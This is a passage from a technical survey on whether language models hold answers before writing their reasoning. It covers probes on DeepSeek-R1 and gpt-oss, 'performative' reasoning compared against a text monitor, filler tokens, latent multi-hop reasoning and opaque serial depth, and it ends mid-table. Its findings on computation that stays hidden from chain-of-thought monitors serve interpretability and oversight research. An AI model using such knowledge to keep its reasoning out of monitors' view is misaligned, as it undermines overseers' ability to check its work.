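P(answer) = softmax(Wh + b),

where W has a row for each possible answer. Training adjusts W and b to give the recorded answers a high probability and leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on new questions. Its target is normally the answer the model gave, right or wrong, whereas a truth probe classifies statements as true or false.

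An attention probe reads every position in the prefix and learns which ones to rely on. In a simple version, a learned vector q gives each position a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights for an average:

αᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

P(answer) = softmax(W · Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ + b).

Suppose a prefix has three tokens with scores of 0, 3 and 0. Their weights are about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05, so the prediction depends almost entirely on the middle token. A linear probe at the last token would miss an answer represented only at the middle one.

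Pooling also gives the probe more ways to compute an answer that the model has not computed. If one token's vector contains evidence against option A and another's contains evidence against B and C, their average can lead the probe to predict D, even though the model does not represent D as the answer at any position.

### Early answers in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and on gpt-oss-120b. They took questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and held out 528 for testing. They trained one probe per layer on prefixes of random length, then applied the same probes to 157 questions from GPQA Diamond.

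At each point in the reasoning, they compared the probe's prediction of the model's eventual answer with a forced answer and with the judgement of a text monitor. The monitor, another language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the option the model seemed likely to choose. They instructed it not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning.

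The best probe predicted R1's final answer 88% of the time on MMLU-Redux and 68% on GPQA Diamond, averaged over all positions. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were well above chance from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. The probe was above chance while R1 was still processing the question. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

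To put a number on this contrast, the researchers divided the reasoning into twentieths, fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, and averaged the difference between the slopes:

performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|.

If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% over the chain while the monitor's rises from 30% to 100%, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.7 and the rate is 0.5. If both rise by 60 points, the rate is 0. The researchers did the same calculation with forced answers in place of the probe.

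| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that R1's reasoning is largely performative on easy recall questions and genuine on hard ones. By "performative" they do not mean deceptive. The difference is less clear for gpt-oss-120b, whose rate of performative reasoning on the harder questions is still about half its rate on the easier ones.

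A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would have a rate of 0, even though it would be detecting answers that the text had not revealed. We would also expect a high rate on any question that is easy to answer directly, because the probe and the forced answer can both draw on the question's content, while the monitor must report only a preference that the text has shown, even if it could answer the question itself. The gap therefore shows that the answer was available early, but it doesn't show that the model had decided on it.

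One of the paper's examples also shows that a confident probe prediction can still change. The question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe predicted option B, which matches Python 2's behaviour, and its confidence reached 90% after the model had considered each option. At step 38, the model's reasoning turned to the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. Stopping the reasoning at 90% confidence would have returned option B.

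### Reconsideration and early stopping

If the probe tracks a belief, its readings should be related to where the model writes that it has changed its mind. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark these "inflection points", which include backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They called a response high-confidence if the probe gave the final answer at least 90% at every step. Of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux responses, 215 met this standard. These contained 0.020 inflection points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

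The paper's abstract says inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts, but a twofold difference doesn't support that. Question difficulty could also explain the difference, since a hard question should both lower the probe's confidence and make the model write "wait" more often.

Timing would be better evidence, but the results are mixed. The researchers looked for steps where the probability of the leading answer changed by 20 points, and checked whether an inflection point followed within ten steps. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after such a shift as in stretches without one. On GPQA Diamond, this pattern disappeared for R1 and reversed for gpt-oss-120b. Changing the window or the threshold also altered the results substantially.

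The probe worked better as a signal for stopping early. When it reached 95% confidence, the researchers ended the reasoning and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This saved 68% of R1's tokens on MMLU-Redux while keeping 97% of its original accuracy, and saved 33% on GPQA Diamond with no loss of accuracy. For gpt-oss-120b, it saved 61% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 26% on GPQA Diamond, keeping 95% and 98% of the accuracy. Lowering the threshold to 80% saved half of R1's tokens on GPQA Diamond and kept 97% of the accuracy. The paper's headline saving of 80% on MMLU-Redux presumably also comes from a lower threshold. Because the probe supplied these answers, the results show that the activations contained enough information to predict them, but not that the model could have stated them at that point.

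### Where probes and forced answers disagree

Linear probes, which read one position at a time, did little better than chance on the same task. The best one predicted R1's answer on MMLU-Redux 32% of the time, when chance was about 28%. Boppana and colleagues infer that R1 does not maintain its answer at every token and updates it only at particular ones. Another explanation could be that R1 represents the answer at many positions but in different forms, which a probe with the same weights for every position would miss.

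Either way, the result makes simple retrieval less plausible. To give a forced answer, the model might have to combine information from several tokens, which would be something between reporting a stored estimate and computing a new one.

The mismatch was different in smaller models. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux experiment on four distilled versions of R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The probes became more accurate as these models reasoned, while the accuracy of forced answers stayed roughly flat. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answers were about as accurate as the probe early on, then became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning. The researchers tentatively blame the unnatural prompt. They also suggest that a model interrupted late may base its reply too heavily on whatever it is computing at that moment.

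If that is right, forced answers from these models miss information that is already present. In the full-size R1, however, when the probe and the forced answer disagreed at the start of MMLU-Redux reasoning, the forced answer more often matched the model's final choice. The forward passes after the cue may have added computation that the probe could not perform, or the probe may have failed to read an answer that was already there.

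Some probes are trained directly on forced answers. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. In gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on MATH-500, this rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. It came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. They conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty. But they removed every chain where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and such questions probably account for much of the early decoding on MMLU-Redux. The disagreement with Boppana and colleagues may therefore be smaller than it looks.

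Scalena and colleagues then trained attention probes to tell whether the model had no guess, a temporary guess or its final guess at each step. Stopping at the final guess saved up to 55% of the reasoning with little loss of accuracy. The probes run without a cue, but they were trained on labels produced with one. They therefore predict what the model would say if interrupted, and their accuracy doesn't show whether the interruption reveals a current belief or triggers new computation.

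*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) avoids such labels. It finds a direction in the activations by comparing continuations in which the reasoning commits to an answer, continues neutrally, or expresses doubt. Another language model drafted those continuations, so the direction may partly detect confident or doubtful wording.

### Arithmetic worked out along the way

The clearest evidence against early answers comes from Kudo and colleagues, who gave Qwen2.5-7B arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Given three worked examples that show how to write out the steps, the model solves such problems almost perfectly. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable, layer and token position on 10,000 problems, and tested it on 2,000 more. Since every problem of a given type has the same layout, each probe always reads the same point in the calculation.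 This avoids the main weakness of the linear probes on R1, which had to work at any position in free-form text.

| Quantity in the problem above | Best probe accuracy before the reasoning | Best probe accuracy during it |
|---|---|---|
| B (one step) | 50.5% | 100% |
| A (two steps, the final answer) | 17.9% | 97.4% |

Across nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy for A before the reasoning was between 17.8% and 26.0%. It was exactly 17.8% for five of the models, probably because the probe always guessed the most common digit. Reordering the equations so the model could calculate as it read made little difference. The models seemed to make some progress on B while reading, and the probe recovered B 67% of the time in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

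That early progress seems to have had little effect on the written solution. Kudo and colleagues replaced activations from one problem with those from another, one equation and four layers at a time, and checked whether the model's output changed to match the other problem. Replacing activations in the question had little effect on the final answer, while replacing them in the latest relevant steps of the reasoning often changed it. In Qwen2.5-7B, even the written value of B depended on the line just before it and hardly at all on the original equation. However, they kept the text of the earlier steps fixed while doing this. Once the text contains "B = 5", the model can read the value there and doesn't need an earlier copy.

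The model also had no need to compute the answer early, because the worked examples showed every step written out. The study establishes that models can solve such problems without having a final answer in readable form beforehand, but it doesn't rule out that they form one early in other settings.

### Predicting success before the first word

Probes can also predict whether a model will succeed, which is easily mistaken for knowledge of the answer. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B would solve a maths problem with written reasoning. The model solved half the problems, so guessing would score 50%. On three sets of problems for each model, the probe scored between 60.0% and 76.4%.

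As a baseline, the researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to make the same prediction from the text alone. It scored between 53.5% and 69.1%. The probe scored 1.6 to 7.3 points higher, but in five of the six comparisons BERT achieved more than two-thirds of the probe's improvement over guessing. Much of the signal was therefore in the wording of the problem.

The same study includes a forced-answer test that separates predicting success from having the answer. The researchers told Llama partway through its reasoning to stop and give the answer in two or three words if it already knew it. The success probe had done best on Olympiad problems, at 76.4% before the first word. But on those problems the forced answer matched the model's eventual answer only 21% of the time after 30% of the reasoning, and only 57% of the time after 99% of it. The low agreement at 99% suggests that the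 instruction may have worked badly. Still, a model can represent a problem as hard or easy without having solved it. The researchers also limited each solution to 512 tokens, and solutions to Olympiad problems averaged about 400. Some failures may therefore be solutions cut off by the limit, which a probe could predict from the type of problem.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found that success becomes harder to predict when the model reasons for longer. They measured their probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On maths problems, raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high raised its success rate from 87% to 92%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This fits the idea that long reasoning settles outcomes that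 were open at the start. But a nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so the information may have remained in a form that is harder for a linear probe to detect. The nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one in a related test, which was to predict the model's average success rate.

### Recall and multi-step problems

The type of task could explain why Boppana and colleagues find early answers and Kudo and colleagues do not. A model can often recall the answer to an MMLU question as it reads, but each step of an arithmetic problem depends on the previous result. Kudo and colleagues make this point about earlier work that shares an author with *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which combines steering with probes applied before the reasoning. In that earlier work, the probe could predict answers about sports but struggled with logical deduction.

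Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this more directly by applying the same kind of probe to twelve tasks. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model that they had trained on the tasks. One task, Parity, asks whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In the smaller model, the probe's probability for the right answer stayed near 50% while the model counted, then rose above 90% after the last digit. On a task about paths between points, the probe could read the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or cycle. Without written reasoning, the models did little better than chance on both tasks.

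On simpler tasks, Xu and colleagues did find a signal in the first few tokens of reasoning. They describe it as a coarse "gist" of the answer that comes from matching patterns, and report that it too became stable only near the end. The contrast appears within single models, so differences between models or probes can't explain it. A stored estimate is therefore a reasonable hypothesis for recall questions, but on problems that take several dependent steps, an early forced answer is more likely to be a guess or the result of work done after the cue.

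### What the probe may have learned for itself

Even on recall questions, an accurate probe may have learned to answer the question on its own. The activations encode the question and its options, and a probe trained on thousands of examples might learn which kinds of option tend to be correct. It might also predict the model's answer even if the model hasn't formed one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict numbers far ahead, even though the model doesn't need to plan them.

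Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can solve the task only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

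| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have achieved its score largely by memorising words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) later objected that a control task of this kind rewards pure memorisation and looks nothing like natural language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations, which accounts for the effort needed to extract the labels.

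Control tasks don't transfer directly to final answers. Words recur between training and test sentences, but each question normally appears only once, so memorising a random answer to one question doesn't help with another. A control therefore needs some other recurring feature, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the position in the reasoning. Its probes predict whether an activation taken from written reasoning will help the model when patched into another run. One control gives every activation from the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed the shuffled version, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

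Boppana and colleagues trained an identical attention probe on random labels, and it predicted R1's answers only 28% of the time. They take this as evidence that their real probe reads out information and does no extra computation. That doesn't follow, because a probe trained only on random labels can't learn to predict real answers, so it would score at chance even if it were powerful enough to solve every question. Their linear probe's failure doesn't rule out extra computation by the attention probe either, since it shows only that a weaker probe was not enough.

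A question-only baseline addresses the objection more directly by testing how well a classifier can predict the same target without the model's activations. Afzal and colleagues used BERT. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the question's length and its word frequencies, which reached AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.68 at low reasoning effort, compared with 0.78 for the linear probe. But both studies predicted whether the model would succeed, and Boppana and colleagues report no such baseline for predicting the answer itself. A more demanding baseline would use another language model of similar ability, since word counts can't show what a capable reader could infer from the question.

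Kudo and colleagues ensured that no equation appeared in both the training and test problems, so memorising equations such as "2 + 3 = 5" would not help a probe on the test.

### Separating the answer from the next option mentioned

A probe can also detect an option because the model is about to name it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested for this with an artificial reasoning task in which the model considers several named candidates. They chose positions just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. They trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the final answer.

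In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 97% of the time (chance was 23%) and the second 22% (chance was 19%). The final answer became easy to read from the activations only when the model was about to write it. The probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, and right 86% of the time one token before. A researcher who tested probes mainly at such points could mistake a signal of the next word for evidence that the model had reached a decision.

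Han and colleagues also checked whether their probe was too weak. When they added an artificial trace of the right answer at a tenth of full strength, accuracy rose from 22% to 32%, so the probe could detect a fairly faint signal of that kind. It might still miss a real answer in some other form. They then tried probes of increasing size on activations from before the reasoning. Accuracy rose from 30% to 96% on the training questions but stayed at chance on new ones, so the probes could not learn to solve the problem themselves, at least on this task.

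The result reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on ordinary exam questions from MMLU, using an attention probe over the whole prefix as Boppana and colleagues had done. The final answer was now easier to predict than the next option mentioned. The probes beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 points for the final answer and 23 points for the next mention. The final-answer probe still beat that baseline by 40 points at positions before the reasoning had referred to any option by letter. Han and colleagues can't say which change caused the reversal, because the model, task, positions and probe all differed. An earlier attempt on a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 had found almost no early signal, but that probe covered only 64 tokens at a time.

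The Qwen3-8B experiment also provides the best evidence that a probe for the final answer does more than solve the question. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12% of the time. A probe that had learned to find correct answers would have predicted the correct answer more often than the model's wrong one. However, the experiment's probe could have learned from features of the questions which mistakes the model tends to make, and the 80% includes positions where the reasoning had already named the answer. Repeating the comparison using only positions before any option appears in the text would better test whether the model already had an answer.

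## What models can compute without written reasoning

A correct forced answer is weak evidence that the model had already stored that answer if the model could have worked it out after the cue. Researchers can measure how much a model can work out that quickly by asking it questions and allowing no written reasoning. If a model solves a problem under those conditions, it could probably also solve it when interrupted at any point in its reasoning.

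### Questions answered at once

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, collected 907 fairly easy competition maths problems, about two-thirds from an American middle-school contest. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of the problems right when it had to begin its response with the answer.

Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a student who had qualified for the AIME, a selective high-school contest. These estimates give a time horizon, the problem length at which a model succeeds half the time. When the prompt stated each problem five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems estimated to take a student three to four minutes. One was to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, and the model correctly answered 105 (7 × 5 × 3) without any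 working. These times are rough because the model estimated them itself.

Some models do far better on plain arithmetic. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked thirteen models to multiply two four-digit numbers, which is far harder than the running example, 17 × 24. Without written steps, Gemini 3 Flash got 96% right, Kimi K2.5 92% and Opus 4.5 72%.

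Models can also combine facts without writing down the link between them, which researchers call latent multi-hop reasoning. In one two-hop question, the model has to name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. To answer, it has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right. Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

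A correct answer to a question that links several facts doesn't always show that the model combined them. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it can answer without working out the year. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

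In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts to rule out shortcuts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. A model that can state two facts separately may therefore still be unable to combine them without written reasoning.

Opus 4.5 solved 91% of Greenblatt's problems with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, about twice as many as it solved without reasoning. When a model can solve a problem only with reasoning, a correct forced answer is more informative because the prefix probably contributed something, though that could be only a partial result.

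### Extra positions without extra depth

Filler tokens are content-free text, such as dots or counting, placed between a question and its answer. They give a model more positions to compute at without letting it write down anything useful. In a model with L layers, n filler tokens add n × L layer computations, but the longest chain of dependent steps leading to the answer's first token is still L steps long. DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers, so 100 dots add 6,100 layer computations, but the longest chain is still 61 steps.

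Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure the length of this chain. It builds on Google DeepMind's definition of opaque serial depth as the longest path through a computation that avoids any "interpretable bottleneck", such as written reasoning. In the multiplication example, a model could use two dots to compute 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 in parallel, but it would still need a later layer to add the results.

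Early tests gave little evidence that language models could use filler text, such as dots, to do extra computation. Lanham and colleagues saw no gain from dots in 2023, and Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it. GPT-4 may have been an exception. It gained about ten points on GSM8K in one test that year, but showed no clear gain on three other kinds of maths problem.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that transformers can learn to use filler. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM, where the task is to decide whether any three short digit strings in a list add up to zero in every place, ignoring carries. The strings 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. On lists of twelve strings, the model's accuracy was 100% with dots and 66% without them, which was close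 to guessing. It could learn lists of six with or without dots.

Filler works well for this puzzle because its steps don't depend on one another. At each dot, the model can add one pair of strings in one layer and check in the next whether a third string brings the total to zero.

Training the model to use the filler dots was difficult. It succeeded when half of the training examples included the written sums of all the pairs. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, it did no better than without them. It also failed to learn in eight of nine runs when the examples had steps that each depended on the last. Most written reasoning has steps like these, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

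By the end of 2025, some large models benefited from filler text in the prompt without special training. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each competition problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Dots and the dummy text "lorem ipsum" worked about as well. On generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 raised its accuracy from 47% to 59%.

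A commenter asked whether the prompt's wording could explain the gain. It had told the model that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem", which might have led it to expect a harder task or to take more care. Greenblatt then varied the wording and the filler separately:

| Prompt given to Opus 4.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space | 51.1% |
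| Filler, with no description | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| Description of extra space, but no filler | 45.8% |

The gain depended on the filler being there, and the description made almost no difference. Greenblatt ran this check on only one model.

Repeating the problem also raised Opus 4.5 to 51%, and it helped weaker models more reliably than filler did. Every word in the second copy can attend to the whole problem, unlike in the first, so repeats may help the model read the question better as well as give it more positions for computation. Greenblatt estimates that repeats lengthen a capable model's time horizon by about 0.4 doublings, a factor of 2^0.4 ≈ 1.3, which would take a model from three-minute problems to four-minute ones.

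### Following a calculation through the dots

These scores don't show what happens at the filler positions. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The prompts put the filler after the question and ended with "Answer:".

The largest gain came on small systems of equations. In one example, bec = 50, cad = 2 × bec − 21, and the model must find 2 × cad − 29. The prompt also defines irrelevant variables. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and, on an easier version, Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler before the question did not help on any task. We would expect this if the gain comes from working on the question, because tokens before the question can't attend to it.

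The researchers applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network. They subtracted each token's average across examples, added up the scores, and ranked the numbers that appeared. For equations that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, they found:

| Step | Value in the example | Among the top two numbers | Among the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| bec (given in the prompt) | 50 | 2% | 51% |
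| 2 × bec | 100 | 11% | 64% |
| cad | 79 | 82% | 97% |
| 2 × cad | 158 | 61% | 93% |
| Final answer | 129 | 22% | 80% |

The prompt doesn't contain 79, so the model must have computed it, and 79 was readable through the lens much more often than the 50 it came from. The final answer was also fairly often readable before the "Answer:" cue. A model can therefore make some progress towards an answer before the cue if it has tokens in which to do so. But this model's prompt included instructions and worked examples for answering immediately after the filler, whereas a model forced to answer partway through its own reasoning gets no such warning.

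An addition problem shows the order of events more clearly. Suppose the question asks for the atomic number of tungsten (74) plus that of carbon (6), and ten dots follow. For questions of this form that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the lens read each number best at these points:

| Position | Layer | Number | Share of examples where it ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "Filler:" label, just after the question | 50 | First atomic number (74) | 78.7% |
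| One of the dots | 51 | Second atomic number (6) | 57.8% |
| The position that produces the answer | 59 | Sum (80) | 88.5% |

The model retrieves the two facts at different positions, and their sum becomes clearest only where the answer is due, a few layers from the top. This is completion, in the terms of the earlier multiplication example, because the parts are in the cache before the cue and most of the evidence for the sum comes after it. The lens could have missed an earlier sum in a form it can't decode, although the Jacobian lens found all three numbers at the same positions and layers as this lens did.

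When the model answered wrongly, both atomic numbers were still readable but the sum was largely missing. Across the filler positions, the sum ranked among the top two numbers in 22% of correct examples and 2% of wrong ones. So in most failures, the model recalled the atomic numbers but did not add them. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these questions only from 21% to 24%.

To test whether the model used what it had stored, Brauer and colleagues transplanted parts of the KV cache. They ran the model on two related questions, a donor and a target, and replaced the target's keys and values at the filler positions with the donor's before the model answered the target question. If the filler positions held nothing the model used, this replacement should not have made the donor's answer more likely.

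In one version, both questions required adding the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. With 100 dots, the transplant raised the donor's answer from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. On the equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th.

Transplanting only some of the positions also worked. For sums of two atomic numbers, the researchers used 50 dots and pairs of questions that differed only in the first element. Transplanting all 53 positions in the filler region moved the donor's answer up 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the lens often revealed the first number moved it up 65 places, and transplanting the other 41 moved it up 12 places. The model therefore used information at the positions identified with the lens.

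However, the model printed the donor's answer in only 13% of cases on the single-fact questions and 6% on the equations. The target's question was still in the cache, and the model could go back to it. The donor's filler may also have carried copies of the donor's inputs along with its results, so a transplant alone can't show how far the calculation had got. The lens readings are better evidence of that.

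Baherwani and colleagues tried to show that a model can use a property of an answer before writing it. They told Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the product of two four-digit numbers was odd. It did so for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with filler, and its accuracy on even products did not fall. But a product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, so the model could have followed the instruction by checking their last digits, without computing the product.

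### Results that depend on the model and the prompt

Filler doesn't help every model, and a model that gains on one task may gain nothing on another.

| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Systems of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | Brauer and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Nested arithmetic | 16.7% | 18.0% | Greenblatt |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Nested arithmetic | 34.5% | 32.7% | Baherwani and colleagues |
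| DeepSeek V3.2 | Four-digit products | 70.6% | 77.9% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Opus 4.5 | Four-digit products | 71.8% | 81.8% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B | Four-digit products | 69.6% | 69.2% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| GLM-5 | Four-digit products | 42.2% | 39.2% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nested arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% | Greenblatt |

Ten copies of the problem raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the same task to 68.3%, so its fall can't be explained by an inability to use extra positions. A June 2026 study of time horizons found almost no overall effect from filler and a moderate one from repeats. Some models may still gain a lot on some tasks, since an average over many models and tasks could hide large gains.

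The type of filler matters too. Baherwani and colleagues tried seventeen kinds on Qwen3-235B, including Fibonacci numbers, animal names and the digits of pi. The kinds that most reduced multiplication accuracy when the prompt had no worked examples tended to improve it most when the prompt had five or ten. On a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, animal names cut accuracy from 91% to zero. The model had switched from short answers to long outputs, so the drop reflects that switch more than worse arithmetic.

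Some published gains are also too large because researchers discard replies that contain written reasoning. When Baherwani and colleagues let Opus 4.5 write its own counting before answering arithmetic problems, it wrote out reasoning in 61% of its replies. They discarded those replies, and 67% of the rest were correct. When they supplied the start of the answer, which prevented nearly all such reasoning, accuracy was about 57%. The model had presumably reasoned more often on hard problems, so discarding those replies left an easier sample. They couldn't supply the start of the answer for Opus 4.6, so its apparent gain of 30 points on arithmetic is doubtful.

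The most serious challenge to the idea that models compute over filler comes from an experiment that blocked attention. With no worked examples in the prompt, counting as filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on four-digit products from 57.3% to 60.9%. Baherwani and colleagues then stopped the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question. Nearly all of the gain remained, with accuracy at 60.7%, even though those positions couldn't have computed anything about the question. The filler may have helped by changing what the answer position attends to, or by moving that position further from the question.

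This doesn't overturn the findings on DeepSeek V3, where the lens revealed results specific to each question and the transplants changed the output. Opus 4.5 also fits the computational account better, because with the word "pause" as filler, it gained 8.9 points on products when the filler followed the question and only 1.6 when it came before. But a higher score with filler doesn't by itself show that a model used the extra positions to work on the problem, so that has to be tested for each model and task.

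### Answer cues as extra room

An answer cue also puts tokens between the preceding text and the model's answer. A cue such as "Therefore, the final answer is", followed by an opening answer box, is roughly ten tokens long. In DeepSeek V3, ten dots were enough for two separate facts to become readable before their sum did. A forced answer after a cue of that length could therefore depend on computation the model did while processing the cue.

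One could test this by keeping the prefix and the final words of the cue the same and varying the amount of filler between them. If a model stopped at "17 × 20 = 340" prints 340 after a short cue but 408 when ten dots come first, it had probably not finished computing 408 at the cut. If it prints 408 at every length, it may have already stored the answer, or it may be good enough at multiplication to compute it in a few passes after the cut.

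The test would need two controls. First, the model must benefit from filler on similar problems, since otherwise unchanged accuracy would mean little. DeepSeek-R1 would be a natural candidate because DeepSeek built it on V3, whereas the effect of filler on Qwen3-235B varied with the type of filler and the number of worked examples. Second, the researchers should repeat the test with the filler unable to attend to the question or the prefix, because dots also separate the cue from the printed 340, which could make the model less likely to copy it. If accuracy rose just as much with attention blocked, extra computation at the dots could not explain the gain.

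No published study seems to have varied only the length of the cue on truncated reasoning. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* compared five cues, and Carlon and colleagues compared three, but changing a cue's wording changes its meaning as well as its length. Carlon and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length, which controls for the number of positions before the cut but not for how much the model computes after it. Baherwani and colleagues say they have not yet tried ordinary reasoning text as filler.

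## Interventions that test for a stored answer

A probe or a lens can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", so the model had to identify the country without naming it. From layer 12 of 28, a simple classifier identified the country from the activation at the prompt's last token with 92% to 100% accuracy. Yet replacing that whole activation with one from a prompt about a city in another country had no effect at any layer tested up to layer 20. The same swap at the last token of the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital 85% of the time. The model was therefore using the information at the city's name, not what the classifier read at the end of the prompt.

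To find out whether a forced answer comes from a stored one, a researcher has to interfere with the suspected store and see whether the answer changes. Steering adds a chosen vector v to an activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Noising replaces an activation with an average over many runs, which removes whatever was specific to the question. Attention blocking stops later positions from attending to a given position but leaves the activations there unchanged.

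Blocking usually works by setting an attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. The other weights then increase so that the total is still one. If the weights on three earlier tokens are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, blocking the second changes them to 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Blocking can therefore change the output even when the blocked token held nothing useful, so experiments need a control that blocks an unimportant token.

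### Confidence ratings in Gemma 3 27B

Kumaran and colleagues used all of these methods to test whether a model caches its confidence before anyone asks for it. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with the answer it had previously given, then asked it to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They focused on the line break directly after the answer and the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its rating. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier text, so the activation at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. However, the prompt opens by announcing a question and an earlier answer, which may hint that an evaluation is coming.

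| Intervention | Effect at the line break | Effect at the final colon |
|---|---|---|
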